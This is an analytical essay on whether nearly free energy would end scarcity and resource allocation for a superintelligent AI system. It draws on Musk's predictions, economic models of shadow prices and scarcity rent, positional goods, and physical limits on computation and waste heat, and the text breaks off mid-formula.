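# Whether cheap or free energy would make resource allocation unnecessary for a superintelligent system

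## The claim that cheap energy ends scarcity, and the terms needed to test it

A post-scarcity economy is a hypothetical economy in which people can have nearly everything they want at little or no cost. Some people expect a superintelligent system to bring one about. Such a system would be an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Proponents argue that it would get energy and materials so cheaply that scarcity, prices and trade would end. Sceptics answer that something always stays limited, however cheap energy gets, and some add that the parts of a very large system would go on competing for it.

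### Musk's predictions

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, is the most prominent person making the claim today. "Money won't matter in 2036," he told the editor-in-chief of The Economist in July 2026. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he argues that people want money because it buys food, housing, transport and entertainment, so money would have no use if AI and robots provided more of these than any human could consume. He said that vast numbers of robots with vast amounts of intelligence would produce a "quasi-infinite economy".

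Musk has said this often, with varying confidence. In January he told podcast listeners not to bother saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, a forecast that Fortune (2026) summed up as a world of "zero scarcity". In March he said only that money would stop being relevant at some point. By late September he said it was "not clear" that money would matter. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) points out that he has kept pushing his timeline back. The year 2036 is probably the least useful part of the prediction, because the argument behind it doesn't depend on the date.

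Musk brought energy into the argument in the March conversation, when he spoke by video to Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast and a yearly Abundance Summit. The recording was released on 17 March as Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said that AI "down the road" will not use human currency. He said it will care about power and mass, or "wattage and tonnage", a phrase that originated in this conversation and now circulates without its context.

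He also gave a sense of scale. Imagine a civilisation that uses a million times as much electricity as the Earth does now. It would still, he said, be using only about a millionth of the Sun's output, and it would long since have satisfied every human desire; a thousandfold increase would probably be enough for that. The solar figure is wrong, though in a direction that helps him. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the world's electricity use averages about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, so a millionfold increase comes to roughly one hundred-millionth of the Sun's output. There is even more room above present use than he claimed. (Filling that room would take something like a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light.)

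Musk, the person best known for predicting the end of money, also predicts that AI will keep track of two limited resources, wattage and tonnage. An AI that cares about them presumably does so because it would rather have more, and because a watt used for one job can't be used for another. The two predictions are compatible because they concern different parties. The prediction about money rests on the *satiation* of human goals, the point beyond which more resources add nothing to their fulfilment, since people can eat, watch or live in only so much. The prediction about wattage and tonnage concerns what AI will want, and Musk gave no reason to think that those wants run out.

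Musk was more specific about the limits on present-day AI. In The Economist's interview, he said that AI depends on whichever is the limiting factor, chips or electricity. Outside China, AI chip production is growing faster than new power comes online, so electricity and cooling are the limit. China has plenty of electricity, but American export controls keep it short of chips. Once data centres in orbit have solved the power problem, he expects chips to become the limit again outside China too. Economists call a limit a *binding constraint* when it is actually reached, so that relaxing it would improve the result. In Musk's forecast, plentiful energy shifts the binding constraint outside China from electricity to chips, at least for a while.

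In the latest version of the prediction, physical units replace money. Musk spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson on a podcast broadcast on 20 October 2026, and 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese account of the conversation, lists the main points. Musk predicts that AI that only handles text could raise world output by something like 20 to 30 per cent, and that humanoid robots could raise it far more because they rearrange physical matter. Once production outgrows the limits of the Earth's surface, he expects state-issued currencies to stop working and people to measure value in power, mass and energy instead. But a unit of value is only useful to somebody who has to compare one thing with another, so people who measured value in these units would still be making such comparisons.

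Much of the public response to the July interview was mockery. Vinod Khosla, a veteran technology investor, took the prediction more seriously, but said money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, takes Khosla to be separating two problems, since a society may have the technology to produce plenty for everyone but lack the political will to share it. An essay in Fair Observer goes further and attributes much of scarcity itself to rules, arguing that legally enforced ownership makes land scarce and credentials make labour scarce.

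This is partly true. A landlord who keeps a building empty creates a shortage that no physical limit requires. But land under a house can't also grow wheat, regardless of who owns it or what the law is. Khosla's condition mainly concerns whether people would get a share of the abundance. It doesn't settle whether the system that produced the abundance would still have to choose how to use what it had.

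### Whether superintelligences would have an economy at all

AI safety writers had already argued about that choice on one of their discussion forums, after an essay appeared on 28 December 2024. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argued that AI able to replace human labour will make human contributions to production less important relative to everything else, and so weaken society's incentives to care about people. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and "capital" in the essay includes factories and data centres as well as money.) Other posts about the economics of advanced AI followed.

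One forum user was baffled that people ask what superintelligence will do to the economy, or expect an economy made up of superintelligences. The user thought a superintelligence with good values would simply create a utopia, and that an AI that could neither do that nor explain how to do it should not be called a superintelligence.

L Rudolf L accepted responsibility for starting the trend, and replied that an economy exists wherever there are decisions about scarce resources. Superintelligence does not imply an infinite supply of everything, if only because the universe has a limited number of atoms. L Rudolf L added that several superintelligences might well exist side by side if AI improves gradually rather than in one sudden leap. L Rudolf L granted that a collection of sufficiently intelligent things may end up acting as a single agent, but thought it a mistake to assume that outcome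 and stop thinking, and compared this to Marx's refusal on principle to plan how a communist economy would work. The reply describes the trend as recent, so the exchange can't be older than the last days of 2024 and probably dates from early 2025, more than a year before Musk named 2036.

I̶t is tempting to score this as a win for one side, but the two were partly using one word for two things.

The puzzled user seems to have meant by "economy" a system of buyers, sellers and firms. L Rudolf L meant any situation in which somebody has to decide what goes where, which is close to the usual definition. Tax Research UK (2025), a blog on political economy, describes economics as being about decisions on how to allocate scarce resources to meet needs and wants. That definition doesn't require money, prices or a second party. A single mind alone in the universe, with a fixed stock of atoms and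 more than one use for them, would have an economy in this sense but no market. The finite number of atoms therefore supports only the modest half of L Rudolf L's reply, that there would still be an economy in this sense. Trade also requires the other half, the existence of several agents with separate holdings.

### The terms, in one kitchen

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating allocation, trade and competition as the same thing, and a small example is enough to show how they differ. In this example, a family has one oven and solar panels that produce more electricity than they can use, so running the oven costs them nothing. It is four o'clock, dinner is at six, and the oven holds one dish at a time.

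If the family puts the bread in the oven now, the roast can't go in. A resource has *scarcity* when using it for one purpose leaves less for another purpose that somebody also wants. In this house, oven time is scarce but electricity is not. The *opportunity cost* of baking the bread is the value of the best alternative given up, which here is the roast. The pizza and the apple pie don't add to it, because only one of the three could have gone in. The family bears this cost even though it never gets a bill for it. A *shadow price* expresses the same idea as a number, the gain from one more unit of a resource, whether or not any money changes hands.

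*Allocation* is deciding which uses get which resources, by any method. A family sharing an oven can let a parent decide, draw up a rota or toss a coin. Someone who lives and cooks alone still has to allocate the oven among different dishes.

*Trade* is voluntary exchange between parties that hold separate resources. For example, a family with bread but no lemons might swap with a neighbour who has a lemon tree but no bread. Money makes it easier to trade with strangers but isn't part of the definition, so the end of money would not by itself end trade.

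*Competition* is rivalry between parties that want the same resource for different ends. The elder daughter wants the oven for a friend's birthday cake and the younger one wants it for pizza. If both only wanted to get the family's dinner on the table, they would still have to decide what goes in first and might disagree about the best order, but they would not be competing in this sense.

The younger daughter is also a *sub-agent* of the household, meaning a part of a larger system that has its own objective and chooses among actions to pursue it. She can plead, bargain or get to the kitchen first. The oven timer is also part of the household, but it isn't a sub-agent because it rings after forty minutes whatever anybody wants. A programmable oven that reschedules its heating to save power is harder to classify.

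The family's electricity is free of charge, but physicists use "free energy" in a different sense. *Thermodynamic free energy* is energy that can do useful work, and a system can run short of it without losing any energy. When the oven has finished, all the energy it used still exists as heat, first in the kitchen and then outdoors, but little of that heat can do work such as running the food mixer. Heat at temperature *T*₁, in surroundings at a lower temperature *T*₂, can yield at most a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of itself as work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a kitchen at 25 °C (298 kelvin) and a garden at 10 °C (283 kelvin), that fraction is about 5 per cent, and it shrinks as the kitchen cools. The family therefore uses up thermodynamic free energy even when its electricity costs nothing, and free energy in this sense may be very expensive.

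### Four steps from cheap energy to no rivalry

With these terms it is possible to take the claim apart. People usually state it as one leap, from cheap energy to a world without economics, but it has at least four steps:

1. Energy becomes very cheap.
2. Everything else then becomes cheap as well.
3. The system stops trading with others.
4. Rivalry inside the system ends.

Each can fail while others hold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

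Whether energy becomes very cheap depends partly on how much of it the system wants. Sunlight is free, but someone has to build the collectors and find space for them, and a price that is negligible for a household might be significant for a user that wants a million times the world's present supply. A low price per unit also doesn't mean that the quantity is unlimited.

Making anything takes energy, and with enough of it we can get fresh water from the sea or metal from very poor ore. This makes it appealing to infer that cheap energy would make everything cheap, but the inference fails if something other than energy makes some things expensive. In the kitchen example that was oven time, and in Musk's account of the AI industry it is chips.

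Trade could continue after goods became cheap if another party held something that the system wanted and could not make. Trade could also end while goods were still scarce, if a powerful enough system took what it wanted. The end of trade is therefore poor evidence that scarcity has ended.

Rivalry within the system is distinct from both external trade and scarcity. A superintelligent system with no trading partners might contain many sub-agents that compete to use the same energy for different ends. A system whose parts all served one objective might be severely short of every resource and still have no internal rivalry.

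None of the four steps, even the last, amounts to the end of allocation. Allocation would end only if scarcity did, and that could happen in two ways. Either every resource would have to be so abundant that no use interfered with another, or the system would have to reach a point where it had no use for more. Musk's argument about money relies on the second condition and applies it to people.

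## Economic theory: what happens to other prices when energy is free

A resource stops being scarce once its shadow price, the gain from one more unit, falls to zero. Free energy brings the shadow price of energy to zero. An example with only two resources is enough to work out how free energy affects the shadow prices of other resources.

### Two jobs, two resources

Suppose a system can run two kinds of job. Each run of job A is worth 3 and uses 4 units of energy and 1 unit of compute (time on the chips). Each run of job B is worth 2 and uses 1 unit of each. The system has 160 units of energy and 100 of compute.

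Job A is worth more per run but takes a lot of energy. If the system ran only A, the energy would run out after 40 runs, worth 120 in all, and 60 units of compute would sit idle. If it ran only B, the compute would run out after 100 runs, worth 200, with 60 units of energy left over. The best plan is 20 runs of A and 80 of B, which uses up both resources and is worth 220.

Now give the system a little more energy. All the compute is busy, so it can't add a run, but it can replace a B with an A. That takes 3 extra units of energy and gains 1, so energy has a shadow price of 1/3. An extra unit of compute is worth more. To use it without any extra energy, the system cuts a third of a run of A and adds one and a third runs of B, for a net gain of 8/3 − 1 = 5/3. (As a check, 160 × 1/3 + 100 × 5/3 = 220, the value of the whole plan.)

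If energy becomes free in any quantity, only compute limits the system. Both jobs use the same amount of compute, so the system runs only the more valuable one, A, 100 times. This plan is worth 300, which is 80 more than before. One more unit of compute would allow one more run of A, so compute's shadow price rises from 5/3 to 3, and the system loses more than before if it wastes any compute.

The same thing happens if energy becomes plentiful gradually. With less than 100 units of energy, the system runs only B and leaves some compute idle, so an extra unit of compute is worth nothing. Between 100 and 400 units of energy, an extra unit of compute is worth 5/3. Beyond 400, compute is the only binding constraint and an extra unit is worth 3, even though the chips are the same.

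In the final case, the system again has 160 units of energy, but only 10 runs of A and 20 runs of B are useful. Those runs take 60 units of energy and 30 of compute, so the system has plenty of both left over, and both shadow prices are zero.

| Situation | Best plan | Worth | Shadow price of energy | Shadow price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 energy, 100 compute | 20 A, 80 B | 220 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
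| Free energy, 100 compute | 100 A | 300 | 0 | 3 |
| 160 energy, 100 compute, demand capped | 10 A, 20 B | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Satiation, not free energy, ended the scarcity here. The cap on demand worked even though energy was still limited, but only because there was enough energy to finish those 30 runs. With only 50 units, the system could not finish them, and energy would again have a positive shadow price. Whether a real system would ever reach such a cap depends on its goals.

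There is no money or second party in this example, so a system with no trading partners would face the same shadow prices. (It could use them to divide resources among its subsystems, but they would exist even if it had none.)

### When energy can replace the other resource

The example assumes that energy and compute are *complements*, meaning that the system needs both and can't make up for a lack of compute with more energy. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

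Suppose the system could also make a unit of compute from 6 units of energy and nothing else. At energy's original shadow price of 1/3, that energy would be worth 2, which is more than the 5/3 that the compute is worth, so the best plan would stay the same. But once energy is free, the system can make unlimited compute. Compute's shadow price then falls to zero, instead of rising to 3 as it did without this option, because energy is now a *substitute* for compute.

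Fresh water is a real example. If desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 10 cents each, plus 60 cents for the plant and its upkeep, nobody living near the plant would pay more than a dollar for a cubic metre of river water. If electricity becomes free, that limit drops to 60 cents, so cheap energy makes river water cheaper too, but not free, because someone still has to build the plant. The same applies to low-grade ores. Getting the same amount of metal from rock that contains a tenth as much means digging and crushing roughly ten times as much rock. Free energy removes a large part of that cost, but the miner still needs the machines and somewhere to put the waste.

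The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is zero, producers use the inputs in fixed proportions, whatever their prices. If it is above one, producers switch so readily to the input that has become cheaper that its share of their spending rises. If it is below one, the other input's share rises instead.

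*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) cites earlier estimates by Atalay (2017) that the materials and components firms buy from each other are closer to complements than to substitutes, so firms can't easily replace one with another. In the 2025 paper's simulations of six national economies, when firms can't substitute at all, losing one essential input can idle a firm, and the disruption spreads much further than when they can. These estimates describe existing firms, though, and a superintelligent system that redesigned production from scratch would probably find substitutes that present-day engineers haven't.

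The answer can also depend on how one defines the input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well human or AI thinking can replace compute in AI research. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 if the input is raw compute, which makes the two strong substitutes, but about zero if the input is the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models. The paper finds better data for the raw-compute version but also gives a reason to doubt it, so the elasticity is unknown for now.

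### The case for abundance

People who expect abundance are in effect betting on substitutes, and the bet is better than the two-job example makes it look.

Tomas Pueyo, in *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, traces the cost of food, water, shelter and machinery back to the same four inputs: land, raw materials, energy and human work. A truck's parts, for instance, come from ore, oil and leather, with energy and labour added at each step. He then tries to remove the four scarcities one at a time.

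Energy has been getting cheaper for a long time, and he expects solar power or fusion to continue the trend. With very cheap energy, people could afford to convert one chemical element into another, so the Earth's small stock of a metal such as neodymium would no longer be a hard limit. They could grow food on hardly any land by stacking farms indoors under artificial light. With enough skill, they could also live in Antarctica, under the sea or on Mars. In his account, human work is just intelligence, which AI will supply. He considers intelligence the fundamental scarcity and expects more of it to remove the others.

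Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes much the same claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity as data centre production becomes automated. *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, from Conversations with Tyler, covers why energy is the binding constraint on building chips. If that is right, chips are closer to the version of the example in which the system makes compute out of energy, and cheap energy would lower their price.

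The evidence on natural resources mostly favours this side, at least for the foreseeable future. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that this share isn't rising appreciably. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. Rare-earth metals are found at low concentrations throughout the crust, so they shouldn't hold back growth permanently as long as there is energy to mine and refine them. Land isn't close to running out either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, leaving room for more than 60-fold growth.

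Tomas Pueyo's argument is weakest where it goes from cheap energy to unlimited energy. He says that energy may become like water in developed countries, something people pay for but barely notice. But households barely notice their water bills because water is cheap and they want only a limited amount of it, so the comparison depends on limited demand as well as cheap supply.

He does give one example of an input that is free at any scale now in use, the nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser makers pay for the energy to turn it into ammonia, but they can take as much nitrogen as they like without leaving anyone else short. For supply alone to end scarcity, every input would have to be available in this way, including those that a much larger economy would start to use up.

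### Korinek on what stays scarce

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects that there will always be scarcity in the economist's sense, in which a good is scarce whenever its price is above zero, even if it is very cheap. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes post-scarcity as an idea that Silicon Valley picked up partly from science fiction such as *Star Trek*. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says he would rather talk about "material abundance".

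He also objects to the idea that AI will make the prices of all goods collapse, because the prices that guide allocation are relative. Suppose a robot costs as much as ten tonnes of wheat, and then robots become ten times cheaper, so that a robot costs one tonne. A tonne of wheat now costs a whole robot instead of a tenth of one. All goods can become cheaper in terms of the hours people work for them, but they can't all become cheaper relative to each other. Contrary to what people who expect abundance would predict, Korinek thinks energy may become relatively expensive, along with housing and food, while computers, robots and human labour become relatively cheap.

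He predicts which prices will rise by asking whether anyone can make more of the thing. Chips are expensive, but companies can make more of them. An Nvidia Blackwell chip cost about $60,000 when he was writing, and he was certain that the same computing power would be significantly cheaper within a few years. No one can make more land on Earth, though skyscrapers fit more floor space on it and machines may eventually settle elsewhere. The *Mona Lisa* is irreproducible for a different reason, which is that even a perfect copy would not be the original.

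Patents and copyrights belong to neither group. They put a price on things that people could share without anyone having less, which Korinek calls artificial scarcity. This fits awkwardly with his definition of scarcity, that one use leaves less for another, because a patented drug formula is not scarce in that sense, although its price may be very high. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes price as a "shadow of residual scarcity and institutional power", which seems a better summary. Positive prices in a world of cheap energy would therefore be weak evidence of scarcity unless we knew whether they came from physical limits or from the law.

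Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn the distinction between reproducible and irreproducible inputs into a formal model. Machines can do all human work in it, and output is

*Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*)^*α* × *M*^(1 − *α*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is machines, *L* is human labour, and *M* is a fixed factor that stands for minerals or matter. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and sets the shares of income. Each unit of *M* earns (1 − *α*)*Y*/*M*, and because nobody can add to *M*, this return rises in step with output. Take *α* = 0.9 and let machines and labour together multiply a thousandfold. Output then rises about 500-fold, and so does the return on each unit of *M*, while the return on each machine falls by half. Eventually another machine isn't worth building, and accumulation stops.

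This result assumes that technology stands still, so it does not imply a low ceiling on growth. In a similar model by Trammell and Korinek, technology keeps improving, and output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. With a share of 5 per cent, output would grow twenty times as fast as technology improves. Both models also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between the fixed factor and everything else. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed factor's share of income rises towards 100 per cent and output does hit a ceiling. This was the case for compute in the two-job example once energy was free.

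Over the very long run, Korinek expects technology to get better at obtaining energy and materials and at converting each into the other. He suggests that "matter or equivalently energy" may eventually be the only irreproducible factor left. In the lecture he is more tentative and says this is beyond his expertise, but he considers it a huge economic question because the bottleneck will be the most valuable thing.

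Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, comes to a similar view from ecology, though he is much less optimistic than Tomas Pueyo. He argues that extreme technology could reduce the limits on various resources to a single limit on energy, because with enough energy people could recover even minerals scattered through the environment. Energy could then serve as the common unit for pricing everything else.

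Cheap energy would end scarcity only if it made everything else cheap, which requires that energy can replace everything else. But people would then use energy to get metals, water, farmland and compute, so the demand for energy would include the demand for all of these. The better energy is as a substitute, the more of it a large system has reason to use, and the less likely it is to remain free. Musk's remark that AI will care about wattage and tonnage is more consistent with this demand for energy than with the end of scarcity. Whether supply could still keep up with that demand depends on physics.

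### Song's model of where the savings go

Most of the argument so far has been about supply. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, also considers demand and reaches a result that doesn't fully support either side.

The model has three goods: an automated good, which machines produce ever more cheaply; a good in fixed supply, such as land; and a general-purpose resource, which people can consume directly or put into the machines. All prices are measured in units of the resource. Everyone owns some of the resource and some land. Competition keeps the price of the automated good equal to its production cost. People divide whatever they have left after buying it between land and the resource in fixed proportions.

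Song wants to know what happens to *scarcity rent*, the income that goes to the owner of a resource because its supply cannot be expanded. The answer is one line:

*pS* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*)

Here *p* is the price of land and *S* the amount of it, so *pS* is the total rent. *M* is now the total stock of the general-purpose resource. The automated good has price *q* and quantity *X*, so *qX* is the amount of the resource that goes into making it. The ratio *β*/*γ* is how much people spend on land for each unit of the resource they consume directly. The formula follows because people consume directly whatever the machines don't use, *M* − *qX*, and spend *β*/*γ* times that amount on land.

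Automation therefore raises the rent on land exactly when it lowers total spending, *qX*, on the automated good. A fall in the unit price *q* does not guarantee lower spending, because people may use so much more of the good that *qX* stays the same or rises. This is why Song calls a sector "abundant" only when total spending, and not just the price, shrinks towards zero.

Which way spending shifts depends on what Song calls curvature, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. Curvature is high for a good that people soon tire of and low for one they can always find a use for. Song solved the model for identical people, each with 10 units of the resource and one plot of land, and let the machines become 100,000 times as productive. The results for each person are as follows.

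| Curvature | Spending on the automated good, before and after | Rent on land, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.2 → 9.95 | 3.8 → 0.05 |
| 1 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| 1.8 | 7.2 → 0.1 | 2.8 → 9.9 |

At a curvature of 1.8, people consume about 1,200 times as much of the automated good as before. Since its price has fallen 100,000-fold, they spend almost nothing on it and use the savings to bid up the rent on land. At a curvature of 0.6, they consume about 160,000 times as much, and rent nearly vanishes. Making the automated good now takes 9.95 of each person's 10 units of the general resource, which leaves almost none to consume directly or spend on land, so the low rent does not mean that scarcity has ended.

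A similar distinction applies to compute. Song first takes a fixed stock of chips that become ever more productive while demand for their output stays constant. The rent on the chips falls from 64 to practically zero. Then Song puts a hard ceiling on how much the chips can deliver, below what people want, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. A fixed number of chips therefore doesn't guarantee that compute stays valuable. (Constant demand does much of the work in the vanishing case, so this is partly satiation again.)

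Song chose the inputs to test the theorems and didn't fit them to data, so none of these figures are forecasts. The model also leaves out a good deal, as Song's list of failure cases shows. It has no monopolies, no new building in response to high rents, no software or ideas that many people can use at once, and no people who care about their rank. It also has only one fixed good, whereas a real economy might have several that people need together.

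Two less obvious assumptions matter more here. The first is that the stock of the general resource, *M*, never grows, although a system with free energy would presumably have more of it. With a larger *M*, the equation gives a higher rent on land unless spending on the automated good grows just as much. The second is that people can lose interest in the automated good but never in land, because Song's formula for their tastes gives an extra plot some value however many they have. This guarantees that some scarcity survives in the model, so the model can show where scarcity goes when one thing becomes cheap but not that scarcity will last.

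The model describes a market, but its result about curvature applies equally to one system allocating everything by itself. When everyone is identical, nobody has any reason to trade land, and the "rent" is the shadow price that a single planner with the same tastes would calculate.

### Positional goods

Rank is the hardest of Song's omissions to fix with better technology. It is a *positional good*, which people value because it puts them ahead of others, so one person can have it only if someone else doesn't. The essay *Post scarcity is bullshit* makes positional goods its main objection to promises of abundance. It also lists five things it says will never be abundant: physical space, health and longevity, status, security and energy.

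The list mixes several kinds of limit. Status is the clearest case, because only one person can be the richest in a town, even if everyone's income doubles. Health probably doesn't belong on the list. One reader replied that, with good enough technology, keeping a person healthy would take a steady amount of upkeep rather than ever more resources, and another said the same about security. That seems right for safety from fire or disease, but not for safety from an armed rival, which depends on being stronger than the rival. Energy and space are finite but not positional in themselves, and the total can grow for a long time.

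Land is positional in one respect, however, which weakens Tomas Pueyo's answer to land scarcity. He accepts that people pay for a place partly to be near family, friends and other interesting people. New habitats on Mars would add a great deal of land, but none of it would be near family and friends who stay on Earth. Cheap energy can also add floors to a building, but only some of the flats will have the best view.

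Some demand for human work may be related. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) describes how Starbucks increasingly automated its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began to hire more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. The essay concludes that advanced AI would change which things are scarce without ending scarcity. One company's change of plan is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that customers valued something the machines weren't supplying.

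A superintelligent system with no equals would have nobody to outrank, so positional goods give no reason to expect scarcity among its own goals. But if the system served people, it would have to deal with scarcity among theirs. For example, two people might each ask to be the most admired person in the city, and no amount of energy would let the system grant both requests.

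## Physical limits that remain when energy is cheap

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) of energy, counting fuel as well as electricity. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 1.9 × 10¹³ times as much, so human energy use would have to double roughly 44 times to match it.

How long it would take to use the Sun's total output, about 44 doublings from today's energy use, depends on the growth rate. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts average growth in the industrial era at about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use doubles every 35 years, and 44 doublings take about 1,500 years. An automated economy might grow much faster. Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, estimates that it could double roughly once a year, according to *How fast is post AGI growth*, Forethought's notes to a podcast interview with him. If energy use kept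 pace, the 44 doublings would take about 44 years. Another doubling would require a second star, and the nearest is 4.25 light-years away.

### Shulman's sunlight economy

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is enough for only about 13 of the 44 doublings. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman has estimated what an AI economy could do with part of that sunlight.

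About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Collecting 5 per cent of this would give each of the world's 8 billion people a little over a million watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts would run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. At $100 an hour, their round-the-clock labour would cost about $44 billion a year per person (Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion). He adds that the same million watts could run 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each.

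A million watts can run either the 50,000 brains or the 10,000 robots, but not both at once. Even in an economy this rich, someone would still have to decide how much power goes to thinking and how much to lifting.

Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much available energy as the Earth. He also expects the supply of mental work to grow far more than the supply of energy, so a lawyer's time would become thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. Korinek similarly guesses that energy may become relatively expensive even as it becomes plentiful.

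### The energy cost of computing

Computers turn energy into heat, and physics sets a minimum for part of that heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't destroy information for nothing. The laws that govern its atoms never lose information, so when a machine erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give the general rule. A step that takes *n* equally likely states to *m* equally likely states releases at least

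*kT* ln(*n*/*m*)

of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing one bit turns two possible states into one, so it costs at least *kT* ln 2. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule therefore pays for some 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures and no more, whatever the joule cost.

Current chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes that one arithmetic operation erases about 10 bits, which puts the ceiling near 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve about three-millionfold. Condon and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. If all of that went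 into arithmetic, chips at the ceiling could do the same work on 18 kilowatts, roughly the consumption of fifteen American homes. Better chips could therefore increase the amount of computing for a long time without using more energy.

Computing might exceed this ceiling, because Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because it swaps 0 and 1 and its input can always be worked out from its output. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be worked out from a 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can do any computation using only steps that lose no information, which is called *reversible computing*. In principle, then, computation need not use up any energy.

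Reversible computing can require extra memory and time. Bennett's original machine keeps a record of every step, so a computation with a trillion steps needs memory for about a trillion entries. A reversible machine with nothing pushing it forwards also moves randomly back and forth between steps, so it takes on the order of *t*² moves to get through *t* steps. Later designs use less memory but more time, and Condon and colleagues say it is still unknown whether any design can avoid both penalties. They also note that the hardware is not ready for widespread use.

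Some erasure is probably unavoidable in practice. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists memory resetting among the steps that still use energy in a reversible machine, and a computer that keeps taking in new data must eventually erase old data. Condon and colleagues give a reason to hope that even erasure need not waste much energy. Suppose a bit is a single particle that may be in either half of a cylinder. Pushing a piston slowly until the particle must be in the bottom half erases the bit, and letting the piston out slowly returns the work and makes the bit random again. Pushing fast permanently wastes some of the work, so the machine can save energy by running slowly.

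All of these methods save energy by using more memory or more time. A system with free energy and scarce memory would have little reason to use them, unless it had trouble getting rid of the heat.

### Lloyd's limits on speed and memory

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, asked how fast a computer could be if engineering were no obstacle. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least a time *πħ*/2*E* to change into a clearly different state, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most

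2*E*/*πħ*

operations per second. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applies this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as usable energy, through *E* = *mc*², the laptop has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and can perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory depends on the number of states that this much energy can take up in a litre, and comes to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

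To use all that memory, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, which has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, could perform perhaps 10⁴⁰ operations a second with one bit stored on each nucleus.

The speed limit on the total number of operations per second depends only on the energy, so splitting that energy among more logic gates makes each gate slower without raising the total. Even in the best computer that physics allows, a designer who gives one gate more energy to speed up an urgent calculation must slow down the others.

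Error correction, however, would limit the ultimate laptop's speed even if energy were plentiful. Every computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that even with fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, the laptop would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. He concludes that it would have to run more slowly.

### Waste heat

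Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat to space only by radiating it. A perfectly black surface at temperature *T* radiates *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin that is 459 watts. A surface has to be hotter or larger to radiate more heat, and since the Earth can't get larger, it would have to get hotter.

Balbi and Lingam use this to estimate how much the Earth would warm. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin. If human activity adds *Q* watts per square metre from a source such as nuclear power, the surface warms until the outgoing radiation balances the larger total. The warming is

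Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

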